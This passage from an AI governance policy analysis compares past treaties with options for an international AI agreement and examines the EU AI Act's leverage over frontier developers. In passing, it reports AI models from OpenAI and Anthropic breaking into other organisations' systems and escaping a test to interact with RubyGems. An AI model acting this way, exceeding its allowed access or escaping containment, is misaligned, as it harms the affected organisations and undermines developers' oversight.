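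A state can block the treaty alone if the other states' combined share is below the threshold. The United States could not, because the others had 63.9% between them. But its withdrawal gave Russia, whose share was 17.4%, a veto, because the remaining countries had only 46.5%.

Russia won concessions in return for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. Other governments let it count much more of the carbon absorbed by its forests toward its target, and in May 2004 the European Union backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part throughout had met their targets, nine of them with the help of credits from abroad. The collapse of Soviet industry had made the targets much easier to meet. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels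 still rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012, since neither the United States nor any developing country had a binding target.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it. The drafters wanted to bind every state that might build a bomb, but the rule gave each of the 44 a veto. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. About 178 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force.

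The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works even though the treaty isn't in force. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, which has built about nine-tenths of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The United States hosts some of the stations and pays more than a fifth of the commission's budget, although it hasn't ratified the treaty. The commission can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

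The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences, had the easiest start. Its founding treaty needed ratification by any 60 states, and it took effect in 2002, four years after its adoption, without the United States, Russia or China.

An AI treaty that needed members with a set share of the world's AI compute to enter into force would face a worse version of Kyoto's problem. The United States hosts 72% of that compute, so any threshold above 28% would give it a veto. With a threshold between 18% and 28%, the treaty could take effect without the United States, but China could demand concessions for joining, as Russia did with Kyoto. Below 18%, neither country could block the treaty, but its members might have almost no frontier training under their jurisdiction when it took effect.

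A treaty that takes effect once a set number of states have joined, as the ICC's did, gives no single state a veto, but it does not bring in the states that stay out. An AI body could sensibly start with perhaps 20 members and delay only the most demanding duties. For example, members could share test methods and incident reports from the first day, while a duty to limit training runs would begin once they had 90% of the world's compute. States will fund a monitoring body for decades before its treaty takes effect, as they have with the nuclear test-ban commission in Vienna. But seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, and a training run produces no such signal. An AI body would therefore need inspections far more than the Vienna commission does, and states that stayed out would not allow them.

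### DuPont and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging of the six cases. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. It needed the cooperation of a few chemical companies, above all DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

DuPont had opposed regulation for over a decade and had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. By then scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and a lawsuit had made new American rules likely. DuPont preferred an international agreement that would restrict its European competitors too.

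DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs before it had a substitute ready to sell, although the usual account is that it changed sides because it had one. It knew of promising chemicals, but they would cost more than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if the law restricted CFCs. The Montreal Protocol therefore helped create a profitable market for the substitutes. DuPont could also afford the risk, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Even so, in early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone loss over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would end production.

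In the Montreal Protocol negotiations, the Reagan administration, after an internal fight, pushed for deep cuts in ozone-depleting substances, while the European Community wanted little more than a cap on production. They settled on a 50% cut by 1999. The protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption, and it took effect in January 1989. Members later agreed to a complete phase-out. Every UN member state has joined, and the world has phased out almost 99% of the controlled substances.

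Trade limits helped bring in the other countries. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. The limits eventually also covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out would lose its customers and suppliers in member countries, and a company would gain little by moving its factory there. A non-member could be exempted if it showed that it was obeying the rules anyway, so the limits penalized countries more for not following the rules than for not signing.

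China and India still stayed out at first because they expected to need cheap refrigeration. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if both countries joined. The threat of lost trade and the offer of money both encouraged them to join, and it's hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

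The AI equivalent of these trade limits would be a rule barring members from buying models or AI services from developers in non-member states unless those developers meet the treaty's safety standard. This would put real pressure on a small exporter but much less on the United States, because members would be refusing the best products available. When the Montreal Protocol took effect, its members used at least two-thirds of the world's CFCs and could make all they needed. Members of an AI treaty without the United States would have to rely on models about half a year behind, many of them Chinese.

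Trade limits would be more promising if the United States joined and a smaller country stayed out. They would still be hard to enforce against open-weight models, because customs officers cannot stop people from downloading a file. A treaty could instead forbid companies and public agencies from using untested models. Regulators could check compliance with this ban, at least in large organisations.

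### The American exemption from the minimum tax

The global minimum tax was designed on the assumption that some governments would refuse to adopt it. In 2021 more than 130 countries, negotiating through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. The rule applies to groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more.

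If a company pays only 5% on the profits of a subsidiary in a tax haven, the haven can raise its own tax to the 15% minimum and keep the money. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect the missing ten points. If that country also declines, other countries where the group does business can collect them. A government that refused to take part would therefore let other governments have the revenue without protecting its companies from the tax.

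The United States had helped to negotiate the global minimum tax deal under President Biden, but Congress never passed the necessary law. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then drafted a tax increase for investors from countries whose taxes they considered unfair to American companies. In June 2025 the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt corporate groups with US parent companies, and Congress dropped the tax increase.

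The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted a version of that bargain on 5 January 2026. Groups with an American parent no longer face the two charges that reach profits made elsewhere, but they still pay any minimum tax that a country imposes on profits made there. The US government argued that it already had its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, so a second would duplicate it. That argument has some merit, but the American tax lets a company average profits from high-tax and low-tax countries, whereas the OECD rule checks each country separately.

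The exemption saved the agreement. Other countries kept their own minimum taxes, and the OECD's members promised to review the effects by 2029. But the provisions meant for governments that refuse to join no longer apply to the United States, the largest country that refused.

An AI agreement could easily end with a similar exemption for American companies. The United States might accept an international testing standard on condition that other members treat tests by CAISI, or audits under the White House Accord, as equivalent for American developers. This would require little of Washington, and other governments might prefer it to a dispute. But a minimum tax that exempts one country's companies still raises money from everyone else's, while an AI agreement that exempted American developers would leave out most frontier AI development. Recognizing the American tests and audits would be more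 useful if it came with conditions, such as sharing the test results with other members and letting their experts watch some of the tests.

### Threats over the shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, spent years on a plan to cut ships' greenhouse gas emissions, called the net-zero framework. Large ships would have to meet a fuel standard that tightened each year or pay for their excess emissions. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries. In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO’s climate deal sets course*.

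The IMO's procedure makes it hard for one state to stop a new rule. According to the IMO, a rule is adopted if two-thirds of the parties voting yes or no support it. It then takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object within a set period of at least ten months. The 63 supporters in April made up 80% of the votes cast, and the United States registers only around 1% of the world's tonnage, so it had very little formal power to block the framework.

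The United States threatened states that supported the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework. On 10 October 2025, a week before the planned vote, three members of Trump's cabinet said the government was considering action against those states. The possibilities included barring their ships from American ports, restricting visas and imposing sanctions on officials (Shakil and Baertlein, 2025). The secretaries said the framework would raise costs for consumers and create a global tax regime that nobody had authorised. In a later submission, the United States also argued that the framework would promote expensive and unavailable fuels (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026).

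Some of the pressure was apparently personal. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) cites eight anonymous European envoys, officials and observers who confirmed that delegates had reported threats. One European official described summonses to the American embassy in London and threats that relatives would lose their visas.

On 17 October, governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) voted by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision on a global shipping carbon tax for a year, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. The United States and Saudi Arabia had also reportedly tried to require each government's explicit acceptance, instead of treating silence as consent. That change might have mattered even more than the delay because, as the shipping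 association BIMCO (2025) points out, explicit ratification makes it very uncertain when a rule will take effect.

The delay had other causes besides American threats. Saudi Arabia proposed it, and oil exporters had their own objections. Greece dropped its support under pressure from its powerful shipping industry and the United States, according to E&E News' *Trump’s anti-climate crusade crashes EU’s COP30 preparations*. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that supporters also feared a narrow victory wouldn't last, because states with more than half the world's tonnage might object afterwards. Liberia and Panama, which have two of the largest ship registries, both opposed the framework.

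The year's delay didn't produce an agreement. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. By May, most counts had 55 to 59 states supporting it, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026). On 4 December 2026 governments postponed adoption again, to October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. The rules can now take effect no earlier than 2029, two years later than planned.

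The rules may also be weaker by then. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes an alternative text that now looks likely to be the basis for negotiations. The text leaves the new emissions targets blank. It would also let shipowners who miss the target invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, so they could profit from missing it if those investments earned a return.

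Many shipping companies wanted a global rule because they feared a patchwork of national and regional ones. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable framework (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*). Their support didn't save the vote, so Altman's and Amodei's appeals to the Security Council probably wouldn't be enough to get an AI agreement past an administration that opposed it.

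The United States could easily make similar threats against supporters of an AI treaty, and could also threaten to cut off their access to American models or chips. The IMO's rules offered little protection because they governed how states voted, not what might happen to them afterwards. Supporters were also exposed because each had to decide alone whether to risk retaliation. States that promised in advance to respond together would be harder to divide, although Greece broke with the EU, which has much more practice at acting together than a new AI coalition would.

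### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The ICC started without such trouble and has 125 member states, but American pressure now threatens its daily operations. The court claims authority over crimes committed on its members' territory, including by citizens of states that never joined. It has investigated American personnel in Afghanistan and issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders.

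The US government objects that a treaty it didn't join can't give the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over its soldiers. The court's defenders reply that a state may try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, so it may also pass that authority to the court. This argument is weaker for Afghanistan, which had promised the United States exclusive jurisdiction over American troops there.

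Washington first imposed sanctions on individuals, who by August 2026 included nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. AP reported, in a story carried by WOKV, that Microsoft had cancelled the chief prosecutor's email address. Microsoft denies ever suspending its services to the court, according to TechRadar's *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software*.

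On 9 October 2026 the United States put the entire International Criminal Court on its sanctions list. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that Americans and American companies generally can't deal with the court unless they have a licence or an exemption applies. The Treasury also issued four general licences that day. One gives the court 180 days, until early April 2027, to maintain or wind down its dealings, and another covers some telecommunications and office software. The State Department said the 180 days were meant to give the court's members time to address American concerns. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said the aim of the sanctions was "crippling its ability to operate", according to JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026).

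The sanctions reach beyond American companies. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) warns that foreign banks and suppliers may also drop the court, because they could lose their own access to the American banking system. (Human Rights Watch is suing to overturn the sanctions programme.)

The International Criminal Court had prepared for US sanctions by moving its office computers from Microsoft to open-source software, finding new banking and health insurance, and asking the EU for a law to shield European companies that keep working with it, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026). Eight governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, issued a joint statement of support, but AP counted five countries that had announced in the past year that they would leave the court. The court says it will carry on, but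 it's too early to know how well it can.

An international AI body could provoke a similar dispute. If Norway joined and let the body's inspectors into a data centre that an American developer was renting there, Washington could object that Norway was holding an American company to a treaty the United States had rejected. It might not impose sanctions, since inspecting a data centre is much less provocative than arresting a soldier. But if it did, the body would be more exposed than the ICC. A court can hold trials with open-source software and a European bank, while an AI body would probably use American chips and cloud services for its main work and would need American models to test.

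The body could partly protect itself at low cost if it acted early. It could keep its money in banks with little American business, hold its records on its own computers and store copies of open-weight models. These steps could let it keep paying its staff and testing other models during a dispute, but they would not give it access to closed American models.

### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

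Harm that crosses borders doesn't by itself make states cooperate. CFCs and carbon dioxide both do global damage wherever they are emitted, yet the United States led efforts to protect the ozone layer and refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In his 2007 article *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared American estimates of the costs and benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency had expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. One prominent estimate for Kyoto put American costs at $325 billion and benefits at $12 billion.

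These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but the difference is so large that it probably explains much of what the two administrations did. The table compares the six cases with frontier AI on this and two other points.

| Case | Does one state's refusal harm the others? | Do a few firms hold the means? | Is there a profitable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the law restricted CFCs |
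| Kyoto Protocol | Yes | No, most of the economy burned fossil fuels | Rarely, at the time |
| Test-ban treaty | Yes | No, governments do | Partly: nuclear powers can study their weapons without explosions |
| International Criminal Court | Sometimes | No, though a few firms supply the court | None that bears on the dispute |
| Minimum tax | Yes, because profits move | No, thousands of groups are in scope | No, the tax is simply a cost |
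| Shipping framework | Yes | No, though a few registries hold much of the tonnage | Only if dirty fuel becomes expensive |
| Frontier AI | Yes for cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control; less for local misuse | Yes | Probably for testing and security; doubtful for a slowdown |

Frontier AI looks most like the ozone case because so few companies would have to change. The harm would also be similar if the developers' warnings are right, since a model that helped someone make a pathogen, or that escaped its developer's control, would endanger Americans at least as much as anyone else. A US government that believed this would have reason to restrain its own developers even if no other country did the same. The Trump administration either doesn't believe this or thinks falling behind China would be worse.

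Evidence could persuade a government or firm that is holding back, as it persuaded DuPont in March 1988. But the scientists who persuaded DuPont could measure ozone directly. The break-in at Hugging Face was alarming and well documented, yet it left plenty of room for disagreement about whether later models will cause a catastrophe. A scientific panel that narrowed this disagreement might do more than a threat to win American consent.

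AI differs most from CFCs in the alternatives available to companies. DuPont could sell a refrigerator company a different chemical at a higher price, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from AI models and have promised investors much better ones. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, so they could survive a slowdown more easily, though Zuckerberg's scepticism shows that a company in that position may still not want one.

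AI developers would accept a duty to test models and secure their weights much more readily than a request to stop training better models. They could keep selling their products, compliance would cost little compared with training, and a developer that had already invested in safety could gain customers from one that hadn't. DuPont was in a similar position in 1986. A company asked to stop training better models would be giving up its main business, and none of these six treaties got a leading industry to do that.

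## Market access as leverage over developers

A government that hosts no frontier developer can still set conditions for selling AI to its people. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Italian officials had no authority over OpenAI's laboratory in San Francisco, but the company wanted Italian customers. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy, then brought it back four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training.

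The European Union has since written much more demanding rules for frontier models. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### What the AI Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the material it trained on. Providers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a provider has two weeks to notify the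 European Commission, the EU's executive, once its model reaches that threshold or is expected to.

The provider of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these extra duties, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 points out, so they can apply to Chinese open-weight models too.

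The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

According to the Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can now request documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the model's programming interface or source code. A 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to specify which components it wants to see and by what technical means. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

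The main penalty is a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or through negligence, or for failing to comply with a request. Its power to keep a determined developer off the European market rests partly on the same fine, because it "requests" a withdrawal and fines a company that refuses.

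### How the developers responded

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice that explains how to fulfil them. The Code came out in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed nothing, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

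Signing required fairly little change from most of the others. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the safety chapter lets each company define its own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published safety policies with a similar structure. By signing, they showed that they were willing to let a regulator oversee their existing practices, which is useful, but not how they would respond if the Commission asked for major changes.

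Several companies have delayed products in Europe, mostly over laws other than the AI Act. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, months after the American launch, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could interpret images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Google and Apple released their products there within a year. None of these delays shows that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have driven a frontier model out of Europe.

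European officials have had more trouble getting access to models for testing. By May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act, so it relied on developers' goodwill, as UK AISI does. The American export order in June made the wait longer. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes an unnamed EU official admitting that the same problem could arise again. Article 92 gives the Commission a right to access that it lacked in May, but it does not bind American officials.

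### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent evaluation, and how they monitor models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

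Mondaq describes the Commission's requests to model providers as legally binding. Article 101 supports this, since the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't properly supply what it asked for. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but in EU competition law a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer.

Outsiders know that companies replied, but not whether they revealed anything they had wanted to keep secret. In October, according to Arab48, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and had not named the companies or announced a breach. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but gave no details.

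On 14 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The topics she listed match those of the August requests, so these may well be the same requests.

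OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI had not reported an earlier incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has admitted that the Act required a report, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI has signed the Code, which also commits it to report serious incidents, so signing does not guarantee that a company will report them.

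The AI Office has about 125 employees, including many who don't work on frontier models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people for the start of enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, and wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

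### Comply, defy or leave

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can obey them, break them or stop selling there. Let $P$ be its profit from that market before it pays anything for compliance, $C$ the cost of complying, $F$ the fine and $q$ the probability of having to pay it. Complying then pays $P-C$, defying pays $P-qF$ and leaving pays nothing. The developer does best by complying if

$$C < P \quad \text{and} \quad C < qF.$$

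Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and earns €2 billion a year in Europe. The largest fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. If documents and tests cost €100 million, the developer should comply as long as it thinks the chance of the full fine is above 100/1,200, or about 8%. The table shows how this changes with the cost and the probability. (All the figures are invented, in millions of euros.)

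| What the rule costs the developer | Chance of the full fine | Complying pays | Defying pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, for documents and tests | 10% | 1,900 | 1,880 | Comply |
| 500, for delaying its best model | 10% | 1,500 | 1,880 | Defy |
| 500, for delaying its best model | 90% | 1,500 | 920 | Comply |
| 3,000, for giving up a new model | 100% | −1,000 | 800 | Defy |

In the last row, even a fine that is certain to be imposed isn't enough, because compliance costs more than the fine. If the EU could instead shut the developer out completely, the developer would earn nothing by defying it but would still lose €1 billion by complying, so it would leave. However harsh the penalty, a state can't make a company give up more than the state's market is worth to the company. So a state can probably use market access to get tests, documents and incident reports, but not to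 stop developers from training better models.

The calculation leaves out a lot. Many AI developers lose money and value a market for its future growth, which makes $P$ larger than this year's accounts suggest. Some would obey a law because it is the law, or because business customers won't buy from a company that a regulator has fined. But the calculation explains why small countries have little leverage alone. If a market is worth €30 million a year and its rules cost €100 million to follow, the developer leaves.

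Ten such countries could change this by adopting the same rule and accepting the same test results. Their combined market would be worth €300 million, while the developer would pay the €100 million only once. An international AI body could organise this without American consent, since each member would be regulating only its own market. A country could also copy the EU's requirements, because a developer that has already prepared the documents for the EU can submit them to Brazil, for example, at almost no extra cost.

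Whether a European rule improves a model for everyone else is less certain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing arguments. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would be too expensive. Both are probably right, but about different duties. A Brazilian user benefits if a developer trains a dangerous ability out of the model before selling it anywhere, but gains nothing from a report that only the EU receives.

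### When the home government objects

The developer's own government can change the calculation. Suppose Washington would withhold €50 million of federal business from the developer in the first row for complying. Complying would then cost €150 million, more than the expected fine of €120 million, so the developer would defy the EU. An order that makes compliance a crime at home would have an even stronger effect, as with the export letter that Anthropic received in June.

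The US government can also put pressure on the regulator. If its tariff threats made the developer think the chance of a fine had fallen from 10% to 5%, the expected fine would drop to €60 million, and defying the regulator would cost less than complying, even if the US never imposed the tariffs. An outsider would think the regulator was just being patient.

The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened Europe over its digital rules, though mainly those on competition, online platforms and taxes. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. That August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips. After the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974,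 which can lead to tariffs.

In December 2025, US pressure shifted more towards individual companies and people. After the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law. In July 2026 the Commission announced another fine for Google, of €890 million, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", as Soares reports.

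The Commission imposed the fines despite the threats, though the threats may have softened its enforcement. The Google decision of September 2025 reportedly came several days late because the EU's trade commissioner was worried about a tariff deal with Washington. The fine for X came more than a year after the Commission told the company it appeared to be breaking the law, and was far below the legal maximum. The Commission had other reasons for the timing and size of the fines, and nobody can know what it would have decided without the threats.

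The AI Act gives mixed evidence too. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest, and dropped a separate plan that would have made it easier to sue AI companies for harm. American officials had criticised European AI regulation, but so had the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, who in July 2025 publicly asked for a two-year pause. The duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies, and the Commission began to enforce them on schedule. If American pressure were the main cause of the delays, the EU would probably have delayed those duties first.

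Canada gave way much faster. Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025 over its digital services tax, and Ottawa dropped the tax two days later. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends about a fifth. A middle power's leverage over a developer therefore depends on both the size of its market and how much it would lose in a trade dispute.

### Models that never reach the market

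A developer can use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. The EU AI Act treats AI largely as a product, and its duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them "on the market". Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

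Pistillo, who works for Apollo Research, argues that the Act can cover internal models. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into an AI system counts as having placed the model on the market once it puts the system "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use. The Act would therefore cover a developer that connects an unreleased model to its code and tools and uses it. Kwon and Casper think most internal models in regular use would fall under the Act this way.

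One problem with this argument is that the same recital exempts a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential to such a product. A model that writes most of the code for a developer's next product might meet that test, while one that only helps to plan experiments might not.

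The other problem is geography, which may be more serious for an American developer. The definition covers own use "in the Union". Use of an unreleased model by engineers only in San Francisco doesn't seem to qualify, and a developer could keep the model away from its European offices to be safe. The Act also covers AI systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. Slaughter and May consider this provision difficult and potentially very broad. Code written by an internal model and later sold to Europeans might count as such output, though that would be an ambitious reading of the provision.

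The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow and doesn't cover a company that uses AI to develop its next commercial model. This seems right because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product.

The Code of Practice fills only part of the gap. Its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But the Code applies only to models that the Act already covers. Kwon and Casper point out that detailed reports on a model's abilities and test results are due only when a company places the model on the market. Before that, the AI Office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures, so it might hear about a serious incident without knowing what the model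 involved could do.

The Commission believes its powers reach further. It told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Regnier says the Commission can act from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They say the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, sees no clear consensus.

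The Commission has a good case when a developer eventually sells the model, because the duties can then cover its earlier training. The case is much weaker for a model that an American company uses only internally. Even if the Commission won in court, its main sanction would be a fine on the company's other European business, because the model was never on the market and so couldn't be withdrawn.

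The EU could close much of this gap with a law requiring any company that sells a frontier model in Europe to report on its unreleased models as well. California already requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. The EU's leverage would come from a company's sales in Europe, so a European law would not reach a developer that sells nothing there.

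### Other middle powers

A middle power is a state with real economic or regulatory weight that hosts no leading frontier developer. The policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier development through regulation. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, this strategy was always marginal and is now counterproductive. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that laws with effects abroad worked better when few people paid attention to them, and that the US government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He wants middle powers to focus instead on how people and companies use AI at home.

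A working paper by Schwab and colleagues from August 2026 examines what these states have enacted or proposed, covering twenty jurisdictions and counting the EU as one. They read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft legislation, and separately recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, or the reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision in one of these areas.

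Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had them in all four. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions concerned how a system is used almost four times as often as what it can do, so officials usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

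Much of this supports Leicht's description. If only the EU has legally required developers to test their models, nineteen of the twenty jurisdictions have barely tried the strategy he calls marginal, but that also makes it hard to say the strategy has failed. Schwab and colleagues say that the published record can't yet settle the argument, and that states can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

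To test whether regulation is counterproductive, researchers would need to know which products developers withheld, how other governments retaliated, and which accidents the rules prevented. A count of legal provisions doesn't measure any of these. The European record so far includes retaliation over other digital laws and a long wait for access to Mythos, but also replies from more than 30 companies that had no comparable duty to answer anyone else. On that evidence, the results to date can fairly be called "marginal", but the claim that regulation is "counterproductive" is still a prediction.

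Governing local use, as Leicht recommends, would let a country protect its hospitals and schools without a dispute with Washington. Like most of the laws these twenty jurisdictions have passed, it would not prevent an accident inside an American laboratory. According to Schwab and colleagues, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers. If each country writes its own tests, a developer may decide that neither market is worth the cost. A common test based on the EU's would give it much less reason to leave.

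## Chips, equipment and energy as leverage

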